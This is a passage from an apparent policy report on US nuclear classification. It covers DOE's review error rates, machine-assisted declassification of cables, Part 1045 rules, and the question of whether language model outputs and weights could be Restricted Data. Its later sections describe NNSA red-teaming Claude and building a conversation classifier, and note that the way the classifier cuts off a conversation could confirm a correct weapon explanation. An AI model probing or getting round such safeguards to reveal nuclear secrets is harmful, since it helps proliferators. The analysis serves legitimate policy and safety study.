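The overall rate also combines documents that could reveal secrets to the public with documents that were locked away. At Los Alamos in 2005, inspectors found classified weapon information in one of 135 new unclassified documents, which was in the technical library. At Sandia, another weapons laboratory, they found two such errors among about 170 unclassified documents. The combined error rate is about 1 percent, roughly DOE's lower estimate for the 1970s. These two laboratories had more errors than most sites, so 1 percent is probably too high for DOE as a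 whole, but 0.16 percent understates the risk of releasing secrets at the sites that held the most.

Quist thinks a large review can avoid errors only at great expense. People put secrets in documents that don't need them, so a reactor expert checking a reactor report may not recognize a secret about weapon design. Some technical secrets are implied rather than stated, and only a very knowledgeable reader will notice them. Even after a correct review, someone may file the document in the wrong place.

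### Machine-assisted review

Since 2022 the State Department has used machine learning to help declassify its cables, the messages between Washington and American embassies. The program's designers trained a model on human reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then compared the model's decisions on cables from 1997 with those of human reviewers. The American Historical Association notes that the model only imitates the reviewers, without understanding the cables.

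The Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department* puts this pilot's accuracy at 97 percent of that of manual review. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because nearly all old cables are harmless. In the following year's review, of cables from 1998, the department released 98 percent as far as its own interests were concerned. A program that approved every cable without reading it would have released every secret and still been right 98 percent of the time.

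Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024) give more useful figures in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*. Their model scored each of the 1998 cables from 0, for those most like the cables reviewers had released, to 1, for those most like the cables they had withheld. Cables with scores in the middle went to a person. At first the model classified about 61 percent of the cables with confidence. After reviewers checked a random sample of its decisions and the team retrained it on the results, that share rose to about 92 percent.

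| Check by human reviewers | Cables checked | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| First check, cables the model would release | 1,587 | 99.9% |
| First check, cables the model would withhold | 1,427 | 86.9% |
| Second check, cables the model would release | 2,037 | 99.5% |
| Second check, cables the model would withhold | 405 | 58.1% |

The model rarely released something that a reviewer would have withheld. At the second check's rate, 100,000 released cables would include about 500 such errors, compared with about 2,000 if the department had released everything unread. The model was much worse at choosing what to withhold. In the second check, reviewers disagreed with about 170 of its 405 decisions to withhold. This did little damage, because people checked every cable the model marked for withholding.

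Stehle and colleagues attribute the low figure of 58.1 percent to human reviewers who had misread the declassification guidance, and say that explaining the policy again solved the problem. If they are right, the check mainly revealed human error. It also shows that agreement isn't the same as accuracy, because a model that learns from reviewers who delete public missile numbers will delete them too and agree with those reviewers almost perfectly.

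People had to review only about 20 percent of the 1998 cables. By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The department planned to keep people involved permanently, partly to catch new topics the model hadn't seen. Cables are unusually easy to review because they are all text in a uniform format. Eric Stein, who led the pilot, told Federal News Network (2024) that the technology "starts to struggle a little bit" with PDFs, photographs and videos. Weapon files would probably be harder still because they are full of drawings, tables and handwritten calculations.

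More recent public evidence consists mostly of plans and studies. In 2025 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president, concentrated on overclassification and the need for common standards, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In October 2026 the board met at a research laboratory for intelligence and security in Maryland (Public Interest Declassification Board, 2026). *AI for Government Archives* (Goldenberg-Hart, 2026) announced a British and American study that used workshops and 27 interviews to examine how AI could help archives with their backlogs. The language models of 2026 can read technical text far better than the State Department's 2022 model could, but no agency seems to have published a comparable test of one on historical nuclear files.

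Judging by the figures in DOE's 25th report, such a test would have to measure both how many harmless pages a model flags and how many secret pages it misses. Suppose a model had screened those 4,031,160 pages, wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones and caught 95 percent of the 1,193 secret ones. People would have had to read about 41,000 pages instead of four million, and about 60 secret pages would have stayed on the open shelves. The page-by-page rule remains in the U.S. Code, so DOE could rely on such a model only by accepting a low score as evidence that a record was "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets.

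## The rules in force: how a classification guide tells science from design

A person or program that screens nuclear files needs a standard for what to withhold. In the United States, Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs how DOE decides which information is Restricted Data, and classification guides turn those decisions into lists that a reviewer can check a page against. DOE wrote Part 1045 in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union broke up, as the department reconsidered what it still needed to keep secret.

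### The reviews of the 1990s

The National Research Council helped start American nuclear secrecy in 1940 by appointing the committee through which Breit withheld fission papers. In 1995, its *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* recommended much less secrecy. The review committee wanted DOE to minimize the subjects it classified and to build "high fences around narrow areas", meaning very strict security for a few sharply defined subjects and little or no classification of the subjects around them.

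Reviewers who follow this advice look for a few well-defined secrets, so they should make fewer mistakes than reviewers who must treat half of nuclear engineering as suspect. Employees are also more likely to respect a rule that rarely protects trivia. But if a reviewer wrongly releases something from just inside a wide fence, it is probably harmless, whereas the same mistake at a narrow fence can release a real secret. High fences around narrow areas therefore work only if somebody draws the boundary accurately.

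DOE was also reviewing its own policy. It had described its *Classification Policy Study* (1993) as the first fundamental review of weapon secrecy since the Atomic Energy Act. In February 1995 the department's under secretary asked Albert Narath, the president of the Sandia laboratory, to chair a broader review, which the under secretary called the first top-to-bottom review since the Tolman Committee. According to DOE's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), Narath's group had to decide which information still needed protection and which could be made public. It had twelve months, so that it could hear from people both inside and outside the department. DOE's *Fundamental Classification Policy Review* (1996) invited public comments on a draft that February, and the final report followed in January 1997.

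One principle from this period was that the government could classify a technology even if the science behind it was openly discussed. This resembles the line in McMahon's first bill, but it is easier to apply because a subject doesn't have to be entirely open or entirely secret. A textbook can explain why two isotopes can be separated while the machine that separates them stays secret. Someone still has to decide when an explanation of the science becomes a description of the machine.

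DOE published Part 1045 on December 31, 1997. It included the rule on private information that the Secretary later applied to SILEX. The Department of Energy (2018) rewrote and reorganized the regulations, and the new version took effect in January 2019.

### What DOE presumes open and what it presumes secret

In the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 1045 lists six areas of information that DOE presumes to be Restricted Data and, separately, fourteen that it presumes to be unclassified. Each of the six is closely related to at least one of the fourteen.

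| Subject | Presumed unclassified | Presumed Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Making nuclear material | General descriptions of production processes and the theory of how they operate | Details of the critical steps or components |
| Properties of materials | Physical and chemical properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys and compounds at standard temperature and pressure | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if they are mainly useful for weapon design and analysis |
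| Reactors | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except enrichment technology | Features of military reactors, especially naval ones, that civilian power reactors don't share or need |
| Weapon safety | The fact that weapons have safety features | Weaknesses that would help someone sabotage, counter or misuse a weapon |
| Tests and performance | The fact, time, place and yield range of American nuclear tests | Specific deployments, yields and capabilities of weapons in military use |
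| Nuclear explosives | The generic effects of nuclear weapons | Detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions, even of retired weapons |

The other eight open areas are basic science, magnetic confinement fusion, uranium and thorium ores, the reprocessing of used reactor fuel, total stocks of special nuclear material, types of waste, health and environmental information, and the mere presence of a material at a DOE site. Some have conditions. For example, DOE can publish its total stock of plutonium only if the figure doesn't reveal the size or details of the weapons stockpile.

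The lists use different tests for different subjects. For production processes, the test is how much detail a text gives about the most important steps. For materials, it is which physical conditions the text describes, since many chemists need to know how plutonium behaves at room temperature, but hardly anyone except a weapon designer needs to know how it behaves inside an explosion. For reactors, it is whether civilian industry uses the same feature. The reactor test is probably the easiest to apply, because an engineer can check civilian power stations without having to estimate how much a foreign navy would gain from the information.

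DOE seems to be stricter about weapons than about the plants that make their material. It presumes that the theory of operation of a production process is open and that "functional descriptions" of nuclear explosives are secret. How much stricter it is depends on whether the word "detailed" in the rule applies only to designs or also to functional descriptions. If it applies only to designs, even a rough account of how a weapon functions is presumed to be Restricted Data. If it applies to both, a rough account falls outside the presumption. The second reading fits better with what DOE has released, such as its 1979 sentence on the principle of the hydrogen bomb.

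The lists also leave gaps. A precise description of an unimportant step in a production process fits neither list, because it is too detailed to be a general description and doesn't concern a critical step. Magnetic confinement fusion is on the open list, but laser fusion, the field in which KMS worked, is on neither. A reviewer therefore has no specific starting point for laser fusion, though the omission doesn't make it secret. "Basic science", by contrast, is too broad, because DOE defines it to include engineering. Read literally, that would cover warhead engineering, so the narrower presumptions about weapons must take priority.

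The director of DOE's Office of Classification can override the presumption and keep a new result in basic physics secret if there is a good enough argument, because "generally" in the regulations means as a rule, "but not necessarily in every case". Until the 2018 rewrite, DOE had to write a justification for each such exception and publish an annual report. It dropped both requirements, arguing that the director would justify an exception anyway while weighing the criteria, and that it had received only one request for the report since 1997. That lack of interest is a fair reason to stop publishing the report, but a weak one for no longer recording justifications, since a later director or an auditor might want to know why an exception existed.

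### Seven criteria and the rule on doubt

Before classifying new information, the director has to take three steps. The first is to make sure that nobody is classifying it for a forbidden reason, such as avoiding embarrassment. Nobody may use classification to withhold information that bears solely on the environment or on public or worker health and safety. These rules would have made it much harder for the AEC to hide its records of radiation experiments on people in 1947. The director then considers the presumptions, and finally weighs seven questions:

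- Is the information so widely known, or so apparent to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would make people doubt the whole system?
- Would publishing it help someone develop countermeasures or otherwise endanger an American weapon?
- Would it hinder nonproliferation by "significantly assisting" potential adversaries with weapons, weapon materials or other military uses of nuclear energy?
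- Would it assist terrorists in making a weapon, producing nuclear material or using that material in an attack?
- Would publishing it harm foreign relations?
- Would publishing it benefit the public, through discussion, education or economic growth?
- Would publishing it help a government program by cutting costs or making the program more acceptable to the public?

DOE assigns no weights to these questions, just as the Tolman Committee assigned none to its criteria in 1945. Most of the Tolman Committee's criteria were reasons for release, but four of DOE's seven questions concern harm and only two concern benefits. Scientific progress, which the Tolman Committee put first, no longer has its own question, although the director can count it as a public benefit.

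The word "significantly" appears in the question about adversaries but not in the one about terrorists. A chemistry textbook might assist a terrorist slightly, so the director can't decide a case on that question alone and has to weigh it against the others.

The director can't classify information if there is "significant doubt" about the need to classify it. This rule favors openness only once the director decides. Until then, people must protect the information as if it were secret. The rule also mentions only initial determinations. Officials use the same seven questions when they consider declassifying existing Restricted Data, but the text doesn't clearly require them to release it if they have doubts.

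### Undue risk and automatic secrecy

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data without regard to harm. Under Part 1045, however, officials can classify new information as Restricted Data only if it fits that definition and they reasonably expect that its unauthorized release would cause "undue risk to the common defense and security".

These two rules are hard to reconcile. Suppose a technician in a weapon factory invents a quicker way to sort screws. Under the Act, the method is data concerning the manufacture of atomic weapons, so it is Restricted Data until the government declassifies it. But it fails the second condition in Part 1045, so the director can't classify it.

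DOE deals with the conflict by presuming that new information is classified until the director has decided. The sorting method would then be secret for a few weeks before becoming open. One could call the director's decision a declassification, since undue risk is the test for both, but Part 1045 gives the power to declassify Restricted Data to a different official, the director of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security. So a strict reader of the Act could say that nobody with the proper authority has released the sorting method. The government would be unlikely to prosecute someone who had relied on the director's decision, and a court would probably have little sympathy for such a prosecution.

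In practice, Part 1045 makes new nuclear information secret until someone reviews it, which is milder than making it secret until someone releases it. The difference matters a lot to people who work for the government, because an official must answer them by a deadline. A private physicist has no such deadline, and Congress hasn't changed the definition that makes the physicist's idea Restricted Data.

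### How a guide topic works

Weighing seven questions for every page would be too slow, so DOE weighs them once for each kind of fact and records the answer in a classification guide. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a guide as a written record of detailed instructions that "explicitly identifies whether specific information is classified". If the information is classified, the guide also gives its level and category. A guide to ordinary secrets must state how long each one stays classified. Restricted Data topics have no end date, because Restricted Data is never declassified automatically.

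Outsiders can't read most of the real guides. Agencies must limit even the unclassified ones to people who need them for their work, since a list of what the government considers important would help a spy decide where to look. The Tolman Committee had the same worry about its own list in 1945. A few topics for an imaginary uranium enrichment plant, with invented classifications, show the general form:

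| Topic | Classification |
|---|---|
| The fact that the plant enriched uranium | Unclassified |
| A general description of the process | Unclassified |
| The presence of a particular metal at the plant | Unclassified |
| The use of that metal in a critical component | Secret/Restricted Data |

Each topic is narrow enough for a reviewer to apply by reading the page. The reviewer only has to check whether the page reveals that the component contains the metal, because the director already decided whether the metal would help a foreign country when approving the topic.

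Modern guides are close to what Manley called "a body of law" in 1946, since reviewers must follow them even when they disagree. But DOE still requires expertise. A reviewer, officially an "RD Derivative Classifier", may classify documents only in subjects he or she knows from work, and must be trained beforehand and again every two years. An expert is more likely to notice when a page reveals a secret without stating it, as a graph or a list of spare parts might reveal the metal.

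The reviewer's name and the guide's short title go on the front page of each classified document, so that others can check the decision. Agencies must also check a sample of their reviewers' decisions from time to time.

Reviewers have more power to keep a document secret than to release it. They can rely on another properly marked document to classify a document or raise its level, but they need a guide to lower the level. They can't declassify anything unless DOE has given them that authority, and a text meant for the public has to go to a DOE official. These limits make it less likely that one careless person will release a weapon secret. They also help explain why harmless documents stay classified, since keeping them that way takes no special authority.

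### Sorting the sentences of a memoir

Suppose a retired engineer from the imaginary plant writes a memoir. It might contain Restricted Data, so she has to submit it for review before publishing. A DOE official compares five of its sentences with the guide and the presumptions.

| Sentence | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 atoms are slightly lighter than uranium-238 atoms. | Unclassified | Basic science |
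| The plant used this difference to separate them. | Unclassified | General description of a process |
| The storeroom held a certain metal, which she names. | Unclassified | Simple presence of a material at a site |
| A critical component contained that metal. | Restricted Data | Detail of a critical component |
| Several workers became ill from the metal's dust. | Unclassified | Worker health |

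The official removes the fourth sentence, but if the memoir also mentions that the storeroom supplied only the workshop that made the component, a reader can still work out what the component contained. Both facts are unclassified, yet together they reveal what the deleted sentence said. DOE calls this classification by association, and a reviewer can apply it to as few as two facts. This is also why the open list covers only the "simple" presence of a material at a site.

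The sentence about illness could cause a similar problem. Health information is open if it relates solely to health, but a sentence about dust from machining the component would also reveal what the component contained. The official could suggest "dust from the workshop" instead. The reader would still learn that the plant had made people ill, but not what the component contained.

Under classification by compilation, DOE can classify a large collection of harmless pieces if their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. An appendix with every supplier the plant ever used might qualify, although no single name would. A reviewer can make this decision only if a guide topic covers it; otherwise it goes to the director. This limit is sensible because almost any thorough piece of research has more value than its separate facts, and a nervous reviewer could cite that to withhold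 the whole work. The censored bibliography of the Nth Country Experiment looks like a compilation of this kind.

Now suppose the engineer also describes how her crew restarted the machines after a power failure, and no guide topic mentions restarting. The official must refer the question to the director of the Office of Classification, who has 30 days to determine whether an existing guide covers it. If none does, the director must apply the seven criteria and answer within 90 days of receiving the text. Until then, everyone must protect the passage as at least Secret. The Army's first approach in 1946 also began with secrecy, but this procedure has a deadline. The answer goes into a guide where appropriate, so the next reviewer won't have to ask.

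### Releasing a fact without its explanation

DOE often releases the fact that something exists or happened but keeps the explanation secret. Several of the fourteen open areas work this way. The public is allowed to know that American weapons have safety features, such as explosives that are hard to set off by accident, so people can debate whether the weapons are safe enough. How engineers build those features into a warhead is part of its detailed design, which stays secret.

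DOE presumes that the time and place of a nuclear test are public, along with a yield range such as "less than 20 kilotons" or "20-150 kilotons". The top of the second range is seven and a half times the bottom, so a historian can tell a large test from a small one, but a weapon designer can't use the figure to check a calculation. A more exact yield isn't necessarily secret, but it falls outside this presumption, so a reviewer would have to look it up in a guide.

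Bare facts became public in this way before there was a rule for it. Quist counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic energy information. He counts Nagasaki as the second because it revealed that a bomb could use plutonium, though neither bombing revealed how to build one.

These early cases also show the weakness of the method, since Groves considered the bare fact that the bomb worked the biggest secret. A fact without technical detail can still be valuable if it settles a question that is holding someone back. Learning that a particular approach to enrichment had succeeded might save a foreign engineer years, even without any numbers, while the date of an old test would not help. A guide therefore has to classify some bare facts too. In a few cases, DOE may refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, if its existence would reveal a secret.

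### Why a leak doesn't declassify

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, information remains Restricted Data even if someone leaks it to a newspaper. The idea goes back at least to March 1947, when, according to Quist, the AEC told its reviewers that they couldn't use releases in foreign countries as authority to declassify certain topics.

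Information can stay classified even after it has been leaked and published. If leaks declassified information, any employee with a grudge could overrule the department. Declassifying an accurate leak would also confirm it to readers.

The rule has an exception for leaks that have already removed this uncertainty. When a disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible", DOE must consider declassifying the information. The most damaging leaks are thus the most likely to end in declassification, which is reasonable because secrecy protects little once everyone believes the leak. But DOE doesn't have to declassify, and it may take its time deciding.

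DOE has less freedom to classify new information in a subject it has already opened. The director may classify such information if the seven criteria support it, but not if the information has been "widely disseminated in the open literature". This limit protects researchers in open fields, who would otherwise risk having their published work declared secret. It doesn't apply to information that is already classified, which stays classified even when widely published.

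### The no-comment rule

Anyone with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the technical accuracy or classification status of information in the open literature that is, or might be, Restricted Data. DOE says a comment can do more damage than the publication did, by confirming the information's location, classified status or accuracy.

The rule also keeps insiders from correcting errors, because denials also reveal information. Suppose magazines have printed explanations A, B and C, and only C is right. An expert who calls A and B nonsense but declines to discuss C has identified C as the answer. The expert can protect C only by giving the same response to all three.

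Quoting can have the same effect as commenting. An insider who copies a magazine passage into a report suggests that the passage is worth believing, so the report needs a review even if all of it came from a public library. The no-comment rule doesn't apply to journalists, who add nothing to the passage's authority by copying it.

The rule of silence lets false claims about weapons stay in circulation and keeps the people best able to explain a safety problem out of the public argument about it. It also leaves private authors without help, as Day found in 1979. The rule works poorly against a determined publisher, because the government can hardly sue without commenting, as the *Progressive* lawsuit showed.

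### Who can challenge a decision

People with access to Restricted Data are "encouraged and expected" to object when they think something is wrongly classified, and agencies may not punish them for it. An agency has 60 days to respond. If the answer is unsatisfactory, or hasn't arrived after 180 days, the person who objected can appeal to the director of the Office of Classification and then to the official responsible for declassification.

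Members of the public can suggest that DOE declassify a subject or ask for particular documents, though they can't easily object to a secret they have never seen. Reviewers go through each requested document line by line and withhold only the classified parts. DOE doesn't accept requests to review weapon blueprints and engineering designs for declassification unless those documents also contain ordinary secrets. The department posts what it releases on OpenNet, a public website.

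DOE must also reconsider its guides at least every five years and declassify any topic that no longer meets the criteria. This is probably the most effective of these safeguards, because changing one topic can open thousands of documents, and outsiders don't have to know what to ask for. But the people who review the guides work for the department that wrote them. Someone who is denied an ordinary secret in a declassification review can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. For Restricted Data, the final appeal stays inside DOE, or inside the Defense Department for some Formerly Restricted Data.

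### The 2026 attempt to give the rules an expiry date

Part 1045 was nearly given an expiry date in 2026. In April 2025, President Trump had ordered several agencies to add "sunset" provisions to their energy regulations, so that each rule would lapse unless officials decided to keep it. On May 29, 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) published a rule that would have added these provisions to 28 parts of its regulations from July 13. Most would have lasted one year. Part 1045 was among seven that would have lasted five years, until July 13, 2031, because they protect the department's staff, facilities, materials and information. The Secretary could then have extended them for up to five years at a time.

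DOE had expected no controversy and used a fast procedure that it had to abandon if it received significant objections, which it did. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that DOE withdrew the rule on July 9, four days before it would have taken effect. One commenter had objected that regulations could expire even if DOE never held the public consultations it had promised. The 2031 date is therefore not in force. But on the same day it published the withdrawn rule, the Department of Energy (2026) had also published an identical proposal under the ordinary, slower procedure, which was still pending in July. If DOE adopts it, Part 1045 will expire five years after the final rule takes effect, unless the Secretary extends it.

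If Part 1045 lapsed, nuclear secrecy would continue, because the Atomic Energy Act would still define Restricted Data as "all data" on its subjects. But officials would no longer be bound by the presumptions in favor of open science, the rule on significant doubt or the ban on using secrecy to avoid embarrassment. The Secretary would no longer have to sign and announce a decision to classify private information. DOE could put some of these rules into internal orders, though the orders might not bind other agencies. A measure meant to reduce regulation could leave the born-secret rule with fewer limits than it has had since the 1990s. DOE would probably renew Part 1045 before it lapsed, since its own reviewers depend on it, but it would have to do so every five years.

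## Language models under the Atomic Energy Act and the NNSA classifier

Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act for laboratories, factories and the people who worked in them, but the Act defines Restricted Data as "all data" on certain subjects, whoever produces it. Language models can produce large amounts of data, and Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, argue that the Act may already apply to them.

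They think that if a model gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb, the answer may well communicate Restricted Data. They see a "high chance" of liability even if the model put the answer together from public sources. They also think the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine what its model produces.

### Outputs built from public sources

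Most nuclear questions have answers that the government declassified long ago. A model can explain fission or a power reactor without raising an issue under the Act, but answers about weapons can raise one.

A model might repeat accurate information that appeared in an old magazine but that the government never declassified. Since a leak doesn't declassify anything, both the answer and the magazine would be Restricted Data on the literal reading. But the government has left the magazine on library shelves for decades without charging the libraries, so a prosecutor who charged an AI company over such an answer would have to justify treating the company differently.

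A model might also combine public facts into an explanation that none of its sources contains. Zhang and Henderson rely on this compilation argument, which comes from the *Progressive* case. It is stronger against a model than against one journalist because the model can repeat the work for anyone who asks. But no court has yet stopped a private author on that ground alone.

Many of a model's answers about weapons will also be wrong. The Act's definition of Restricted Data doesn't mention accuracy, so a mistaken design may count as "data concerning" design, even though keeping it secret protects nothing. The developer usually can't tell which answers are right, and the no-comment rule stops people who can tell from saying which ones are.

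### Weights that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let people use the model only through a service. Others publish them, so anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's filters.

Zhang and Henderson suggest that published weights might be born secret if people can retrieve nuclear weapon information from them. The secrecy would begin when training encoded the information, and it might cover the whole model or only the weights that encode the information. They think only the outputs might be secret if the developer can prevent the model from revealing the information.

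The wording of the criminal law gives this idea some support. The U.S. Code's offence of communicating Restricted Data covers any document or information "involving or incorporating" such data, so model weights might qualify even though nobody can read a weapon design directly from them.

The distinction between open and closed models fits the definition less well. A weapon drawing is still Restricted Data when its owner locks it in a safe. If weights that contain weapon information are Restricted Data, they remain so on the developer's servers. Keeping them there does matter, because the developer hasn't communicated them to anyone. On a strict reading, though, the developer would still be in the position of Quist's uncleared inventor, who originates Restricted Data and has no right to possess it.

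Classifying only the weights responsible for Restricted Data would be very hard. Training spreads what a model learns over many weights that also serve other purposes, and researchers still understand little about how those weights work. In practice, the government would have to classify the entire file, including what the model had learned about unrelated subjects such as cooking and French grammar.

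A model might also be able to work out a weapon design it does not contain, as the Livermore physicists of the 1960s did from library books. Their written results were Restricted Data, but nobody proposed treating the physicists themselves as classified. A model that can reason its way to a design is more like those physicists than like a stolen drawing, except that people can copy it. Zhang and Henderson want the government to test for both open models that contain nuclear information and AI systems that could reconstruct secrets through their own research. The Act gives a possible answer for the first kind, but it is hard to say what would be secret in the second before anyone had asked the system for a design.

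### What the developer had reason to believe

Even if an answer is Restricted Data, communicating it is a crime under the two main offences only if the person has a certain state of mind. Zhang and Henderson describe the less demanding test as reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure the United States. Under the Act, reason to believe that the data will give any foreign nation an advantage is also enough, so the test is somewhat easier to meet than they describe.

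They think a court might not require much proof. In their reading, Judge Warren more or less took the editors' state of mind as given once he had decided the article was dangerous. AI companies have also issued public warnings that a prosecutor could quote. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic wrote that it believed the industry was "substantially closer" to real risks from models in areas including nuclear weapons.

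Such warnings are weak evidence of guilt. A company can believe that some future model might help a weapons program without having reason to believe that a particular answer will. With a chat service, nobody at the company normally reads the answer before the user does. If general warnings were enough to convict, a careful lawyer would tell developers to stop testing for nuclear risks, and certainly to stop publishing about them. The *Progressive* editors faced a similar problem when officials' warnings became part of the case against them.

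The government's case would be much stronger against a developer that published weights after its own tests had shown that the model gave accurate, detailed weapon information. The developer would have acted deliberately, knowing that people in every country could download the file. A court could also step in before a planned release, when the developer "is about to engage" in a violation. The Act may apply most clearly to a hostile user. Someone who questions a model to obtain Restricted Data for a foreign government has the intent that the law on acquiring such data requires, whatever the developer knew.

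### The Secretary's signature

If a company trained a model without government money or secrets, the model's weights and outputs would seem to be privately generated. Under the 1998 rule on private information, the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary would then have to sign and announce any decision to classify them.

That procedure could work before a model is released, but afterward it might do more harm than good. When the Secretary announced the SILEX decision, only the owners had the details, so the notice revealed little. After a notice about an open model, everyone with a copy would know it contained something worth extracting. Even a vague notice might not help, since people would see which model the developer had withdrawn.

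### Speech, software and one injunction from 1979

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether American courts would let the government restrict dangerous AI. They expect the First Amendment to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and probably the text that people produce with a model, but they don't expect it to protect the model's weights.

Mark and Scher base the distinction on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. The courts treated its source code, which programmers can read, as expression. They say the appeals court didn't extend this to object code, the version meant only for a machine. They think weights are more like object code, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. They also point out that *Bernstein* isn't binding precedent and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on software as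 speech.

If Mark and Scher are right, the government could stop the release of open weights without proving direct, immediate and irreparable harm, which it would have to prove to block an article. That would help regulators, because nobody can recall weights after release. But opponents could argue that blocking a language model because of what it might tell people about bombs regulates content, since the model's function is to produce language. Mark and Scher accept that this objection is serious.

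The government might win even then. It would have to show that the restriction was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and courts have tended to defer to the government on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without proof that those organizations planned an imminent attack. In 2008, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but a federal court in Arizona refused to dismiss the indictment. Neither case involved the Atomic Energy Act, but the Arizona case is about the closest existing decision to one on model weights that contain nuclear information.

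Mark and Scher call *Progressive* the only case that squarely addressed born secrets, though Warren never discussed the rule by name. They found that even spies who pass on Restricted Data often face other charges. Ben-Ami Kadish, for example, was charged with espionage in 2008 for giving an Israeli agent about 150 documents, some of which contained Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. Officials also avoid trials because the evidence can reveal or confirm more secrets. A lawyer advising an AI company on the born-secret rule would therefore have to rely mainly on the preliminary injunction in *Progressive*.

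The uncertainty also affects the states. Zhang and Henderson discuss SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties with nuclear and other weapons. They point out that the Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving state law on nuclear information, so federal law may override such a bill. The Act could therefore prevent states from acting even though the federal government has never clearly said it would apply the Act to AI.

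Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and guidance on testing, since private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for small ones. That is sensible, though the guidance would have to be detailed enough to be useful without revealing which nuclear facts matter most. They also wonder whether restricting information is the right tool, and suggest putting more effort into controlling the later steps of building a weapon. Obtaining nuclear material has long been the main obstacle, which supports their view.

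### The Act as a model for secret AI research

Mark and Scher also consider applying the Act's approach far more broadly, to classify AI research itself. Certain methods for building more capable models would then be secret even if a university or company discovered them, and researchers could publish only after the government declassified the work. Mark and Scher compare computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

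The Atomic Energy Act would be a precedent for this scheme but wouldn't authorize it. Mark and Scher find that no agency has the power to classify private AI research, and that the Supreme Court now expects Congress to give clear authority for decisions this important. They also worry about delay, since a new federal rule can require two reviews of up to 90 days each, with a public comment period between them. Approval to collect information from companies can take another 208 days by their count, although the steps they list add up to 268. An automatic rule like born secrecy is attractive partly because it applies to each discovery even before an agency notices it.

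The First Amendment is probably the largest obstacle, because stopping a researcher from publishing is a classic prior restraint. In 1979 the government could point to cities that nuclear weapons had destroyed, while Mark and Scher concede that AI had caused no comparable destruction when they wrote. They advise Congress to include provisions that would justify such restraints, but passing a law wouldn't provide evidence of that kind of harm.

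The effectiveness of nuclear secrecy is also in doubt. Mark and Scher suggest that it may have helped indirectly, since only nine countries have the bomb and no terrorist group is known to have one. But a country that knew how to build a bomb still needed plutonium or enriched uranium. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the physical barriers are much lower in AI, where someone can start development on a personal computer, and they conclude that secrecy would be very hard to enforce without a robust scheme. One could equally conclude that even such a scheme would fail more often than the nuclear one, because it would depend mostly on secrecy.

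### Testing for knowledge a company may not see

A company that wants to avoid revealing nuclear secrets doesn't know what they are. Its staff can ask a model about weapons but can't reliably judge the answers.

Anthropic and NNSA got around this by letting the government do the testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret computing environment in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its experts tried to get the model to help with harmful uses of nuclear technology, an exercise known as red teaming. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in such an environment. It didn't publish the findings because of their sensitivity, so outsiders don't know whether NNSA found anything dangerous.

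After a year of this testing, NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators to distinguish worrying conversations about weapon development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that let the company see it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

The list serves partly as a classification guide, but its readers don't know the secrets behind it. A reviewer with a guide checks whether a page reveals a particular fact. The classifier has to go by a conversation's topic, so it can flag a weapon question even if Claude's answer is nonsense. It could also miss a real secret that came up in an innocent-looking discussion of metallurgy, which is hard to avoid without secret facts to compare against.

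The two sides then had to test the classifier, but NNSA couldn't share classified examples and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic instead used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds more, some harmful and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic refined the classifier using NNSA's feedback, and they repeated the process.

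Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, when it was already running on part of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to the company's other safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the aim as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapon secrets. Anthropic also planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other developers could build similar tools with NNSA.

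The way a company uses such a classifier affects how much secret information it reveals. If the service cuts off a conversation only when the user reaches the right explanation of a weapon, the interruption confirms the explanation, much as an official's selective denials would. Silent monitoring reveals less, as does a classifier that treats every question about designing a weapon alike.

### What the test results can show

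In the preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These three figures are enough to work out the mix of prompts. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so if *p* is the harmful share of the test set:

0.052 × *p* = 0.038, which gives *p* ≈ 0.73

About 73 percent of the prompts were harmful, or between 71 and 75 percent once rounding is taken into account. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. With exactly 300 prompts, the results would have looked roughly like this:

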